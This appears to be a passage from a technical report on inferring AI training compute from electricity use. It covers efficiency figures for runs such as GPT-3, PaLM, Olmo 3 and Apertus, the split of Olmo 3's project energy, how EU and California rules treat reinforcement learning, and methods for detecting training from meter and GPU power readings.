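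| Olmo 3 32B pretraining | H100, BF16 | 1.42 GWh | Chips, servers and building | 1.2×10^24 | 31% | 2.2 | 2.7 |
| Apertus 70B, 6 million hours | GH200, BF16 | 3.4 GWh | Modules | 6.7×10^24 | 32% | 5.6 | 4.9 |
| Apertus 70B, 90 days | GH200, BF16 | 5.0 GWh | Modules | 6.7×10^24 | 21% | 3.7 | 3.3 |

*Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021) reports figures that OpenAI supplied for GPT-3, a speed of 24.6 TFLOP/s and a power of 330 W per V100. *GLaM* (2021) gives the resulting total of 1,287 MWh. The usual V100 has a rated maximum of 300 W, so the 330 W probably includes a share of the server's power. If the 330 W covered only the chip, GPT-3's converted efficiency would fall to 0.43×10^11.

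*LaMDA* (2022) reports 57.7 days of training on 1,024 TPU v3 chips for Google's dialogue model of the same name. *What Language Model Architecture and Pretraining Objective Work Best for Zero-Shot Generalization?* (2022) reports 8.4 million TPU v4 chip-hours for Google's larger PaLM. The PaLM row multiplies these hours by 378.5 W of measured system power per chip, as in *Astronomia ex machina* (2022). The energy figure for BLOOM, built by an international research collaboration, is 1.08 million A100-hours multiplied by the chip's 400 W rating. For Llama 3.1, Meta disclosed 30.84 million H100-hours and a 700 W rating.

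The PaLM, BLOOM and Olmo operation counts use the 6 × P × D formula. *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) uses it instead of measured GPU time because the result doesn't vary with the implementation. That also makes it suitable here, since an operation count based on GPU time would not be independent of the energy. Strictly, P should exclude the embedding parameters, which turn tokens into lists of numbers, but including them changes the total by only a few percent for models this large.

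### Why the runs differ

The published energy figures for the two H100 runs have different boundaries. The Llama 3.1 figure covers only the GPUs, while Morrison and colleagues multiplied Olmo 3's GPU energy by 1.74 to account for other equipment and by a PUE of 1.2. As published, Llama 3.1 appears to have done 2.2 times as many operations per joule as Olmo 3. When both figures are converted to the same boundary, the two runs are within 5% of each other.

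The boundary doesn't explain why Apertus still gets so much more compute per unit of energy. Its GPUs averaged 312 TFLOP/s over the 6 million GPU-hours and Olmo's averaged 305, so the chips worked at almost the same speed. The difference comes from the IT power per GPU, which is 638 W in the Apertus row and 1,129 W in the Olmo row. Some of that gap could be real, because Alps is liquid-cooled and limits each module to 660 W. But without a power measurement from the Apertus run, there is no way to tell whether the assumed 638 W is too low.

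Newer chips can do more computation per joule. Dividing peak speed by rated power gives 4.2×10^11 FLOP per joule for a V100 in FP16, 7.8×10^11 for an A100 in BF16 and 14×10^11 for an H100 in BF16. Achieved efficiency improved by a similar factor, 3.6, from GPT-3 to Olmo 3. Peak speed per chip rose 7.9-fold and the share of it achieved rose 1.6-fold, but IT power per chip rose 3.4-fold.

Low utilization can cancel the efficiency gain from a newer generation of chips. LaMDA's TPU v3 chips did slightly more operations per joule than PaLM's newer TPU v4s, because LaMDA reached 57% of peak speed and PaLM averaged 30% over its chip-hours. If the 57% includes repeated operations, LaMDA's lead would be smaller or nonexistent. Power also varies between runs on the same type of chip. Google measured 326 W per TPU v4 while training the mixture-of-experts model GLaM, 14% less than while training PaLM.

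Most of the runs achieved between 30% and 35% of peak speed, at the bottom of Epoch AI's typical range. *A Holistic Assessment of the Carbon Footprint of Noor* (2026) reports about 100 TFLOP/s per GPU, or 32% of peak, for a smaller A100 run that trained a family of Arabic language models. The 13-billion-parameter version used 55% of the project's 41.6 MWh of training energy, which implies 1.4×10^11 FLOP per joule.

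Some runs have lower MFU. *EngGPT2* (Ciarfaglia, Cipolla and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 21% for pretraining an Italian mixture-of-experts model on up to 512 A100s. MFU dropped to 14% when the model was trained on longer texts and to 8% in the next phase, which ran on 64 GPUs. Speed per GPU can also fall as the number of GPUs grows. When the Apertus team went from 32 GPUs to 4,096 at a fixed batch size, each GPU lost a fifth of its speed, so the same work took 25% more GPU-hours.

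These results suggest that the worked example's 40% MFU is optimistic for a complete run. At 32%, the central estimate for 10 GWh falls from 1.1×10^25 to 9.1×10^24 FLOP, which is below the European threshold. A floor should assume an MFU of no more than 20%, unless the auditor has evidence that the run had few interruptions. Assuming 20% lowers the floor for 10 GWh from 5.7×10^24 to 3.8×10^24 FLOP and widens the total range from a factor of 4.1 to about 6.2.

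The Olmo run is a fair test of the original range because its developers measured GPU power. Treating 1.42 GWh as a meter reading gives a range of 8.2×10^23 to 3.4×10^24 FLOP. The actual compute, about 1.15×10^24 FLOP, is near the bottom of that range, and the central estimate is 40% too high. Most of the error arises because utilization was lower than assumed, and the rest because the GPUs drew about 649 W instead of 600 W.

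### What a bad utilization guess costs

GPT-3's developers disclosed its operation count before anyone published its energy use, so early estimates worked from FLOP to energy rather than the reverse. *Carbontracker* (2020) assumed that the V100s ran at a peak of 130 TFLOP/s and drew their rated power. At that card's 250 W rating and the paper's PUE of 1.125, the run would have used about 189 MWh. The later figure, based on OpenAI's measurements, is 6.8 times as high. Most of the gap comes from lower utilization, since the chips actually ran at 24.6 TFLOP/s.

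*Astronomia ex machina* assumed 28 TFLOP/s and 300 W, which gives about 930 MWh without building overhead. This is only 28% below the later figure because the assumed speed was roughly right, even though the power value is again just a rating.

An auditor who applied the *Carbontracker* assumptions in reverse would convert 1,287 MWh into 2.1×10^24 FLOP. This is well above GPT-3's actual compute, so it is a valid upper bound but useless as an estimate, and the same assumptions would be unsuitable for setting a lower bound.

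### What FP8 does to the ceiling

All the runs in the table used 16-bit formats. The Apertus team also tried FP8 for the multiplications in the linear layers of the smaller, 8-billion-parameter model, switching after about 8 trillion tokens. This raised training speed by 26%, from 6,960 to 8,790 tokens per second per GPU. Training stayed stable for 300 billion tokens, but then the model's prediction error increased substantially, and the team went back to the earlier settings.

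Applying the team's counting program to this model gives about 5.2×10^10 FLOP per token. At that count, the speed rose from roughly 359 to 453 TFLOP/s per GPU. The higher speed is 46% of the GPU's BF16 peak, but only 23% of its FP8 peak. Much of the work, including attention, stayed in 16-bit formats, and faster multiplication doesn't shorten the time that chips spend waiting for each other.

The table shows three possible ceilings for 5 GWh of accelerator energy, starting from 50% MFU in BF16 and 500 W per chip.

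| Assumption about number format | Ceiling, in 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|
| BF16 | 1.8 |
| FP8 with the 26% gain that the Apertus team measured | 2.2 |
| FP8 with the full doubling of speed | 3.6 |

The middle row assumes that power stayed the same, since the team published no power readings from the trial. Using that row as a ceiling would be risky, because the failed attempt is weak evidence of what other developers can achieve. Hernández-Cano and colleagues report that they later made FP8 training more stable by reordering some steps in the network, which also allowed FP8 attention. An auditor who can't rule out FP8 should therefore allow for the full doubling. On Blackwell chips, FP4 could double the ceiling again.

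FP8 can also make the floor too high. An auditor who knew that a run used FP8 and assumed 30% of the FP8 peak would get 594 TFLOP/s, 31% more than the Apertus team achieved. Calculating the floor as if the run had used BF16 is safer, even when the developer has disclosed FP8.

Lower precision also reduces the electricity used for a given amount of training. If the 70B model had trained 26% faster at the same power, it would have used 2.7 GWh instead of 3.4 GWh. An auditor who assumed BF16 would then have underestimated the compute by about a fifth.

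### How much of the test is circular

Developers calculated most of these energy figures from chip-hours, which weakens them as a test. When energy is the number of chips N multiplied by their running time L and an assumed power W, the efficiency is

FLOP per joule = C ÷ (N × L × W)

This expression depends on the run only through C ÷ (N × L), the average speed of a chip. For Apertus, the comparison can therefore test the auditor's assumption about MFU but not the assumptions about power. If the modules actually drew 660 W, the auditor couldn't tell from the published numbers.

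| Run | Basis of the power figure | Basis of the operation count |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI's measurement | OpenAI's published total |
| LaMDA | Google's measurement on an earlier model | Chip-days and utilization |
| PaLM | Google's measurement of system power | Parameters and tokens |
| BLOOM | Chip rating | Parameters and tokens |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Chip rating | Meta's published total |
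| Olmo 3 32B | Measured GPU power, with an assumed power ratio and the operator's PUE | Parameters and tokens |
| Apertus 70B | Assumed 560 W | Program that counts operations |

GPT-3's energy figure is circular in a different way, because it was calculated from the number of operations. Dividing 3.14×10^23 FLOP by 24.6 TFLOP/s gives the chip-time, and multiplying by 330 W and a PUE of 1.10 gives 1,287 MWh. Converting that energy back into FLOP just returns the original count. The speed and power were measured, but the energy total is not independent of the FLOP count.

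LaMDA is even weaker evidence, because its energy and operations both come from the same 1,024 chips and 57.7 days. Dividing operations by energy cancels these figures and leaves each chip's 69.5 TFLOP/s divided by its 289 W. Google had measured the 289 W while training Meena, an earlier chatbot.

Morrison and colleagues point out that the Llama reports all assumed that GPUs drew 100% of their rated power throughout training. Developers can make this kind of estimate before a run begins. *The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South* (2025) does so for hypothetical runs in Brazil and Mexico, multiplying rated GPU power by the number of GPUs, the planned duration and a PUE of 1.3. The results range from 0.3 to 3.3 GWh, depending on the hardware and schedule. Such an estimate is useful for planning a power supply, but it is not evidence of how much electricity a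 run used.

The operation count can be circular as well. For EngGPT2, Ciarfaglia and colleagues multiplied GPU-hours by peak speed and observed MFU to get a total of 5.7×10^22 FLOP. The 6 × P × D formula, with 3 billion active parameters and 2.5 trillion tokens, gives 4.5×10^22, about a fifth less. If the developers had published an energy figure based on the same GPU-hours, it would have agreed with the first total even if that total was wrong.

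PaLM and Olmo 3 provide the best evidence because both have measured power and an independent operation count. But the Olmo measurement covers only the GPUs. Morrison and colleagues got the PUE of 1.2 from the data center's operator and its power provider, but the power ratio of 1.74 is Epoch AI's general estimate, so the run can't be used to check whether that ratio was right for the site.

None of the energy figures in the table is based on a facility or utility meter, so these runs do not test the step from the meter to the chips, which is a factor of between 1.5 and 2.7 in the worked example. To test it, a developer would have to publish an operation count and the utility's reading for the same dates, preferably from a site that did nothing else. Such a reading would be hard to obtain for Apertus because the Alps supercomputer was running other scientists' jobs at the same time.

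## Olmo 3: one training run within a developer's total energy use

Even a developer with its own cluster can't read one training run's electricity use off the utility meter, because it also runs experiments on the same chips. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit in Seattle, has published an unusually detailed account of how much electricity such experiments used in developing Olmo 3, a family of open language models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. Each size comes in an Instruct version, which answers directly, and a Think version, which writes out its reasoning first.

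### How the team calculated the energy

Morrison and colleagues logged GPU power at sub-second intervals on an H100 cluster in Texas, then applied the 1.74 power ratio and a PUE of 1.2. *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (Morrison, Na and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study from the same institute, describes the method in more detail. For each run, the researchers logged a single server and scaled up to the others. The cluster's host had told them that PUE varied between 1.1 and 1.2 with load, and they chose the higher value. At 1.1, the Olmo 3 energy figures would be 8% lower.

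The team also used Frontier, a US government supercomputer with AMD chips, to generate synthetic training data. The energy estimate for this work is less certain. The researchers counted each half of an AMD chip as a separate GPU and assumed that it drew 200 W on average. Their result also matches the one given by the Texas cluster's power ratio and PUE, although Frontier is a very different machine.

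The table breaks down the project's energy use. The paper reports development and data generation as carbon emissions, so their energy figures are those emissions divided by the paper's carbon intensity of 0.332 kg of CO₂ per kWh.

| Work | Machine | GPU-hours | Energy | Share of energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining the 32B model | Texas cluster | 1.05 million | 1.42 GWh | 11.6% |
| All other final runs | Texas cluster | 0.44 million | 0.52 GWh | 4.3% |
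| Experiments, failed runs and ablations | Texas cluster | 6.85 million | 8.30 GWh | 67.6% |
| Synthetic data generation | Frontier | 4.87 million | 2.03 GWh | 16.5% |
| Total | | 13.2 million | 12.3 GWh | 100% |

(An ablation is a test run that leaves out or changes one ingredient to see whether it matters.)

The paper's headline figure of 82.2% for development is a share of the 8.34 million GPU-hours in Texas, so it excludes Frontier. The 1,947 MWh for all the final runs also excludes Frontier, but the 12.3 GWh total includes it.

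Pretraining experiments alone took 2.8 million GPU-hours, more than twice as many as the final 32B run. Work on data mixtures and the short "mid-training" stage that follows pretraining took another 2.4 million, of which the final mid-training runs accounted for only 2.5%.

Morrison and colleagues compare the 82.2% with "about 50%" in their earlier study, but the two percentages measure different things. In 2025 they found that development used 459 MWh and final training 913 MWh. Development therefore used half as much energy as final training, or a third of the combined total. The equivalent share for Olmo 3 is 81%, so the increase, from a third to 81%, is larger than their comparison suggests.

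### What a reading for the whole project would imply

An auditor who attributed all 12.3 GWh to the 32B pretraining run would overstate its energy by a factor of 8.6. With the worked example's central values, 12.3 GWh converts to 1.4×10^25 FLOP, above the European threshold. The run actually took about 1.1×10^24 FLOP, or a ninth of the threshold.

The team's technical report, *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), supports that operation count. It gives 5.5 trillion training tokens for this run, while the energy paper gives 6 trillion. But it also reports 1,960 tokens per second per GPU at 41% MFU, which implies about 8% more operations per token than the 6 × P × D formula. The two differences cancel almost exactly.

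If an auditor attributes all of the developer's electricity use to one training run, the ceiling is still valid but the floor is not. For 12.3 GWh in BF16, the ceiling would be about 3.0×10^25 FLOP, some 26 times the actual figure and too high to be informative. Even with MFU as low as 20%, the floor would be 4.7×10^24 FLOP, four times the actual figure. To set a valid floor for one run, the auditor needs evidence of that run's share of the electricity.

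### Narrowing the reading with dates and job records

The table shows how much energy an auditor would attribute to the 32B pretraining run with progressively better records.

| What the auditor can separate | Energy attributed to the run | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12.3 GWh | 8.6× |
| The Texas cluster from Frontier | 10.3 GWh | 7.2× |
| Pretraining from other work, experiments included | About 5.5 GWh | 3.9× |
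| Final runs from development | 1.95 GWh | 1.4× |
| Final runs of the 32B models | 1.62 GWh | 1.1× |
| The individual job | 1.42 GWh | None |

(The third row assumes that pretraining experiments used as much energy per GPU-hour as the final run.)

A log that records only the type of work each job did therefore leaves most of the problem unsolved. The auditor also needs the developer to identify which jobs contributed to the released model, and can't check this against the meter, because relabeling a final run as an experiment wouldn't change the site's total electricity use.

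Chip-hours work nearly as well as energy for dividing up the total. The 32B run accounts for 12.6% of the GPU-hours in Texas, and 12.6% of that cluster's 10.3 GWh is 1.29 GWh, 9% below the paper's figure. The estimate is low because pretraining drew more power per chip than most other work. The method is much less accurate if the auditor combines hours from different hardware. Including Frontier's hours and energy would give 0.98 GWh, 31% below the paper's figure, because each half of an AMD chip counts as a full GPU but draws about a third as much power as an H100.

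Knowing the dates of the run could be enough in a case like this one. Ettinger and colleagues report that Olmo 3 had a dedicated cluster of 1,024 GPUs, and that pretraining took about 9.5 days on 512 of them and another 35 days on all 1,024. By this schedule, the run used 0.98 million of the 1.09 million GPU-hours the cluster could have supplied over those 44.5 days. If a meter covered only those GPUs, a reading for the right dates would overstate the run's electricity use by about 12% at most. But this works only because the institute gave most of its chips to one job. A company with several large clusters can train a model on some of its chips while experiments continue on the rest.

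Isolating the job gives the auditor the right amount of energy and leaves the conversion to operations as uncertain as before.

### Final runs at three AI companies

The Allen Institute is small compared with the leading AI companies, so its balance between experiments and final runs might not be typical. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that final runs took 9.6% of spending on research and development compute at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. Z.ai and MiniMax are Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026.

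These percentages include synthetic data generation in research and development. On that basis, the final runs of Olmo 3 used 16% of the project's energy, which is within the same range.

The estimates are rough because none of the companies published the cost of its final runs. Denain and Wu converted estimates of each released model's training compute into GPU-hours with an assumed utilization, then multiplied by an assumed price of $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour. An auditor can't use the shares to check a company's declared compute, since the shares already depend on an estimate of that compute.

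They also measure spending rather than operations. Denain and Wu note that experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs, because of failed jobs, debugging and waiting. Final runs therefore probably account for a larger share of operations than of spending.

Each company's figure has its own weakness:

- About 40% of MiniMax's estimated final-run spending is for one video model, Hailuo 02, which could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without any of the Hailuo models, the company's share falls to about 12%.
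- Z.ai's disclosed spending covers compute from outside suppliers but not the company's own hardware, so the true share could be lower.
- The OpenAI figure is for 2024 and relies on press reports about documents shown to investors, which included projections for the last quarter. Epoch AI had to assume how the company spread its research costs over several years. For GPT-4.5, the largest run, it allowed for 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days, a 4.6-fold range in chip-time.

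OpenAI may now divide its spending very differently. Epoch AI reports that the company has committed to about $50 billion of compute for 2026, compared with the roughly $7 billion implied by the 2024 estimates.

That $7 billion includes $1.8 billion for running models for users, which isn't research and development. If electricity use were proportional to spending, final training runs would have accounted for about 7% of all the electricity used for OpenAI's work in 2024. That share covers several released models, so the largest single run would have used less than that.

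### Reinforcement learning and operations per joule

Knowing exactly which jobs produced a model isn't enough to estimate its training compute from electricity use if those jobs used electricity in different ways. The Think models went through reinforcement learning, in which a model writes answers to many problems, a program or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. One group of GPUs generates the answers and another updates the model.

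For the 32B Think model, the team used 20 eight-GPU servers to generate answers and eight to update the model. The answers averaged more than 10,000 tokens and could be as long as 32,768. In a typical run, each step took about 1,000 seconds, and the updating GPUs worked for only 125 of those seconds. Over the whole process, they waited about 75% of the time and drew 130–220 W. Morrison and colleagues report that the generating GPUs drew about 600 W, but this is an estimate, since every energy figure they give for generation equals the GPU-hours multiplied by exactly 600 W and the two overhead factors.

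The next table compares the two kinds of work with pretraining. The operation counts for reinforcement learning are rough, based on 6 FLOP per parameter for each of the 18.7 billion tokens in the updates and another 2 FLOP per parameter to generate each one, since generation needs only a forward pass.

| Work on the 32B model | Average GPU power | Energy | Operations (FLOP) | Share of peak speed | 10^11 FLOP per joule at the site |
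|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 649 W | 1,423 MWh | 1.1×10^24 | 30% | 2.2 |
| Updating the model | 212 W | 12 MWh | 3.6×10^21 | 4% | 0.8 |
| Generating answers | 600 W (assumed) | 86 MWh | 1.2×10^21 | 0.5% | 0.04 |

Generation used almost as much power per chip as pretraining but did about 57 times fewer operations per joule. The true gap is probably smaller, because the token count excludes answers the team discarded before the updates. In a two-hour test on A100s, Ettinger and colleagues measured 1% MFU for generation. At that MFU, the H100s would have done about 28 times fewer operations per joule than in pretraining.

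The chips do so little arithmetic because they generate an answer one token at a time and read the model's parameters from memory at each step. In the A100 test, generation used 43% of the available memory bandwidth. Software changes in the same test raised the speed from 881 to 2,949 tokens per second, mainly by letting the chips keep generating while they received updated parameters. The report gives no power readings for this test, but unless power rose by as much, the chips did more operations per joule. An auditor who had calibrated on the older software would then underestimate the amount of computation.

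For Olmo 3, the effect on an energy estimate is small. Reinforcement learning for the 32B Think model used 7% as much energy as pretraining and required about 0.4% as many operations. The energy figure may be incomplete, because Ettinger and colleagues describe 21 extra days of reinforcement learning on 224 GPUs for an updated version. Those extra days amount to about 113,000 GPU-hours, more than the 95,900 in the energy accounts.

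The effect would be much larger for a developer that spent half of a model's training energy on reinforcement learning. At the Olmo 3 efficiencies, an auditor who treated all of that energy as pretraining would overestimate the operations by a factor of about 1.9. Other developers may generate text more efficiently. Denain and Wu assume 5–20% utilization for reinforcement learning in their main text but give 1–10% in their appendix. The ceiling is the same in either case.

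### Which of this work counts as training compute

The European Commission's guidelines don't mention reinforcement learning, but the computation used to generate answers during it seems to count toward the threshold for systemic risk. The general rule covers all computation that contributes to a model's capabilities, and the answers are non-public data on which the model trains. Computation used for discarded answers would count too. It is less clear whether scoring the answers counts, because the team used a separate 32-billion-parameter model to score some of them, and the guidelines exempt the training of such a model but don't specify whether running it counts.

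California's SB 53 counts reinforcement learning but doesn't mention generation separately. Reinforcement learning requires generation, so the natural reading is that generation counts under SB 53 as well.

For models that don't pose systemic risk, the European Commission defines training compute more narrowly, as computation that directly contributes to parameter updates. A developer could argue that this definition excludes generation.

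The European rules also don't count synthetic data generation if the data are publicly accessible. The Allen Institute published its training datasets, so its work on Frontier doesn't count. That work used 2.03 GWh, 1.4 times as much energy as the 32B pretraining run. A company that did the same work but kept the data private would have to count it.

The guidelines can also treat similar jobs on the same cluster differently. To fine-tune the 32B model on worked examples of reasoning, the team ran four versions of the job in parallel, each on 256 GPUs for 36 hours. They differed only in the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters. The team then merged two of the resulting models. The two runs that produced those models count. The other two only helped the researchers choose, so they probably fall under the exemption for exploratory work, even though all four jobs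 would have drawn about the same power.

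## Telling training from other work behind a shared meter

Besides developing models, a commercial data center may answer users' requests, store data, house other companies' servers and keep idle machines switched on, all behind one utility meter. Meters and records inside the building can help an auditor work out the training run's share of the energy, and frequent power readings can help show when training took place.

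### Submeters and job records

In a building with several tenants, a submeter on each tenant's supply measures that tenant's IT energy directly. If a tenant both trains models and serves them to users, the auditor also needs to know what that tenant's chips were doing.

Cloud companies already keep such records for billing. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) lists chip-hours, accelerator types, power draw and network use among the data they collect, and considers these records usable today. But one provider's records don't cover a customer's own hardware or the work that customer runs at other providers.

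Splitting the Olmo 3 cluster's energy by chip-hours was accurate to within 9%, but this method works less well when some jobs wait much more than others. In *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters*, Lei, Fernandez and colleagues (2026) found that GPUs in an academic cluster did almost nothing for 19.7% of the time they spent in running jobs, and that this waiting accounted for 10.7% of the energy. If both percentages refer to running jobs, a waiting chip drew about half as much power as a working one. If two jobs then use equal chip-hours, but one waits 40% of the time and the other never waits, the second uses 56% of their combined energy. A split by chip-hours would assign it only 50%.

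An auditor could also estimate the energy used to serve users and subtract it from the total. A count of generated tokens isn't enough to make this estimate, because the energy per token varies widely. *LLM-PowerTrace* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) recorded GPU power ten times a second during 1,788 fine-tuning runs and 405 serving runs. The energy per generated token fell by a factor of 17 to 72 as the number of simultaneous requests rose from 1 to 256.

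A log of how many requests were in progress at each moment is much more useful. A formula by Wang and colleagues used such a log and the server's settings to predict average GPU power with a median error of 2.7%, and of 1.3% to 6.1% on data they had not used to develop it. Even a small error matters if serving uses most of the site's energy. If serving uses 80%, a 3% error in the serving estimate becomes a 12% error in the estimate of the remaining 20%.

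### Idle power and shared cooling

Some electricity, such as that used for cooling or by idle shared servers, doesn't belong to any one job, so the auditor needs a rule for dividing it among jobs.

Google's rule for carbon reporting separates a server's idle power from the extra power it draws when working. Schneider and Mattia (2024) explain in *Carbon accounting in the Cloud* that Google assigns a dedicated machine's idle power to the machine's owner and divides a shared machine's idle power according to how much capacity each user has reserved. Google divides the extra power according to how much each user's jobs used the processors each hour, then adds cooling and other overhead in proportion.

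Their example is a cluster with 6 MW of idle power that draws 14 MW by day and 12 MW at night. A high-priority user has reserved all the capacity but accounts for only 75% of processor use by day and 50% at night. A low-priority user accounts for the rest. Suppose the low-priority user is a training run, and day and night each last 12 hours. The cluster then uses 312 MWh a day.

| Rule for idle power | Run's power by day | Run's power at night | Run's daily energy | Run's share |
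|---|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to reserved capacity (Google) | 2 MW | 3 MW | 60 MWh | 19% |
| In proportion to use | 3.5 MW | 6 MW | 114 MWh | 37% |
| Equally among active users | 5 MW | 6 MW | 132 MWh | 42% |

(The equal split comes from *FaasMeter* (2024), a tool for measuring the energy use of small cloud programs.)

Switching from Google's rule to a split by use raises the energy attributed to the run by a factor of 1.9, although the chips do the same work. The choice is mainly a question of fairness in carbon accounting, but for a compute estimate it should depend on how the auditor obtained the figure for operations per joule. If that figure comes from the total power of servers during training, it already includes their idle power, so the run's energy should include a share of idle power in proportion to use. The 60 MWh from Google's rule includes no idle power, so converting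 it with a whole-server figure would give about half the compute estimate that the split by use gives.

The problem should be smaller for accelerators than this example suggests, because Schneider and Mattia report that nearly every machine-learning server at Google is dedicated to one owner. But an owner is an internal team, which may use the same servers for both training and serving.

Shared cooling causes no error if the auditor assigns it in proportion to IT energy and then divides by the site's PUE, because the two steps cancel. Other ways of assigning it can cause an error. With a PUE of 1.2, the cluster in the example would use another 62 MWh a day for overhead. Splitting that equally between the two users would raise the run's energy under Google's rule from 60 to 91 MWh. Dividing by 1.2 would then give 76 MWh of IT energy, which is 27% too high.

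### The rhythm of synchronized training

If the records are missing or the auditor doesn't trust them, changes in power use over time can provide evidence of training. In synchronized training, thousands of chips calculate at the same time and then exchange results. Their power use rises during the calculation and falls during the exchange, which gives the site's load a regular rhythm.

*A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) puts this cycle at one to ten seconds for language-model training on H100s. It estimates that 100,000 GPUs working in step could make a site's load swing by 66.7 MW. That figure is probably near the upper limit, since it assumes every chip drops from its rated power to idle.

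Serving many independent users usually has no such rhythm. The chips process a user's prompt in a short burst of high power, then generate the answer at lower power. Requests arrive and finish at different times, so they don't raise and lower the total load together.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, used only simulated data to test whether the training rhythm is detectable in readings from a whole-facility meter. In their model, one large job takes 90% of the peak power used for AI work, and eight smaller training and fine-tuning jobs share the rest. The large job is either a training run, whose cycle repeats 0.5 to 1.5 times a second, or a serving workload. Each recording lasts five minutes.

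A real training rhythm drifts because every step has to wait for the slowest chip. An overheating GPU or a congested network link can slow the whole run for anything from seconds to hours. Kimpson and colleagues therefore adapted a method from sonar and gravitational-wave research that follows a signal as its frequency changes:

1. Divide the recording into overlapping 16-second frames and measure how strongly the power varies at each frequency.
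2. Score each frequency by how far it stands out from the typical level in the same frame.
3. Find the path through the frames with the highest total score, subtracting a penalty whenever the path changes frequency.
4. Report training if the path's average score is above a threshold that only 1% of recordings without a large training run exceed.

In symbols, the average score of a path is

V = (ΣL − λ × ΣJ) ÷ N

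where L is the score of the path's frequency in each frame, J is the number of frequency steps it moves between frames, λ is the penalty per step, and N is the number of frames.

The tracker detected every training run when the drift, measured as the standard deviation of the rhythm's frequency, was 0.4 Hz or less, and 96% of runs at 1.5 Hz, the largest drift tested. A simpler test that looks for a peak at one fixed frequency detected 98% of runs without drift, but only 59% at 0.1 Hz and 23% at 0.4 Hz.

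A 1% false-alarm rate for five-minute recordings means about three false alarms a day at a site without a large training run. Kimpson and colleagues also combined a full day's recordings into one test, which raised only 3 false alarms in 2,000 simulated days.

The meter has to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. Averaging over a full second reduced detection to 32%, because the high and low parts of a one-second cycle cancel out. A revenue meter's 15-minute logs are useless for this, so an auditor would need a separate meter or access to faster readings.

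The simulation may not represent real sites well. Kimpson and colleagues based its training rhythm on published measurements, but they designed the serving model themselves and have not compared it with real recordings. Their tracker searches only for cycles between about 0.6 and 3.3 seconds long. To find a large run with ten-second steps, they would need to also search lower frequencies and use longer frames.

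### Tests on real GPUs

Researchers have tested related methods on real hardware, but mostly on one GPU at a time. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a current sensor around the supply cable of an H200, a version of the H100 with more memory, and recorded 23.4 hours of training, serving, idling and non-AI work, using a small language model with 168 million parameters.

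His detector learned only from recordings of the work an operator had declared: reading prompts, generating answers and idling. It flagged any five-second window that looked different, and raised an alarm when it had flagged three of the last five. It flagged every window of ordinary training. On a separate test day, it raised no alarms during 28 minutes of serving and one during 8.35 hours of idling. Because the serving test was so short, the true false-alarm rate during serving could still be as high as six an hour.

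An alarm from this detector means that the work was undeclared, not that it was training. During undeclared non-AI work, the detector was in alarm 99.8% of the time. It also depends heavily on complete recordings of the declared work:

- When Kimpson left prompt reading out of the recordings, the detector flagged all of it.
- In a rougher test, a detector based on a few minutes of one serving run flagged 29% of serving on other days.
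- When he trained the detector on answer generation alone but included idling when setting the alarm threshold, the threshold rose so far that the detector missed every burst of training on the test day. It raised no false alarms either, so an auditor would not have noticed the fault.

*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) used a similar sensor on an H200 but trained its classifier on labeled examples. The classifier distinguished training, serving and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, including on language models that were not in its training data. The clearest sign of training was a brief drop in power draw when the chip updated the model's parameters. The drop occurs because memory speed limits this step.

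The classifier in Rahman and Tajdari's *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) uses nine readings that GPUs already report, including power, temperature and memory use, sampled once a second. Across 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, it separated training from other work with 98.2% accuracy. It missed 1.1% of training and mistook 3.1% of other work for training. A classifier trained on one type of data-center GPU was more than 90% accurate on another, but one trained on a consumer GPU was often less than 50% accurate on data-center hardware.

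Deliberate attempts to disguise training lower detection, in some of these tests considerably.

### Other loads that look like training

Detecting a rhythm in power use doesn't identify its cause. Kimpson and colleagues simulated five loads that produce no trained model, including a non-AI program with a training-like cycle, model serving with requests that arrived at regular intervals, and an oscillating power controller. Each of the three classifiers they tested flagged at least 97% of the recordings of every load as training.

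Power controllers cause such oscillations in real hardware too. Kimpson and colleagues found one at 0.31 to 0.45 Hz in recordings from an A100. These oscillations should matter less in a large cluster, because the controllers on different chips aren't synchronized. Their combined swing would grow only with the square root of the number of chips, while the swing from synchronized training grows in proportion to that number. With 10,000 chips, the ratio of the training signal to the controller signal would be 100 times what it is on one chip.

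Some real serving workloads also draw power in a regular cycle. Wang and colleagues kept a fixed number of requests in progress on a server and found that they tended to start and finish together, so power rose and fell with each batch. A company that processes a large set of documents overnight might produce the same pattern.

Ansari noted in April 2026 that no published study gave false-positive rates for detecting training from power readings, and that these readings alone can't distinguish training from other heavy computing such as climate simulation. The rates published since then apply only to the workloads tested. An auditor would need recordings from the site to know how often its normal work triggers a false alarm.

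### Power smoothing for the grid

Data-center operators have good reason to remove the training rhythm from their power use even if they aren't trying to hide training. NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, calls rapid power swings from AI training a "critical" risk, according to E&E News' *AI power demand creates ‘high likelihood, high impact’ grid risks*. A large site's demand could drop by 300 MW in moments and return just as quickly. NERC's *Risk Mitigation for Emerging Large Loads* (2026) recommends that grid operators limit how fast large customers can change their demand.

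Batteries can smooth these swings before they reach the utility meter. *EasyRider* (2026) describes a server-rack power supply that does this. When a rack's power suddenly drops by 80%, the power drawn from the grid changes gradually over tens of seconds, so a one-second rhythm would leave little trace. But *Communication Delay Robust Control of BESS for AI Training Load Smoothing* (2026) cites a finding that one type of grid battery could offset only 40–60% of the fluctuations.

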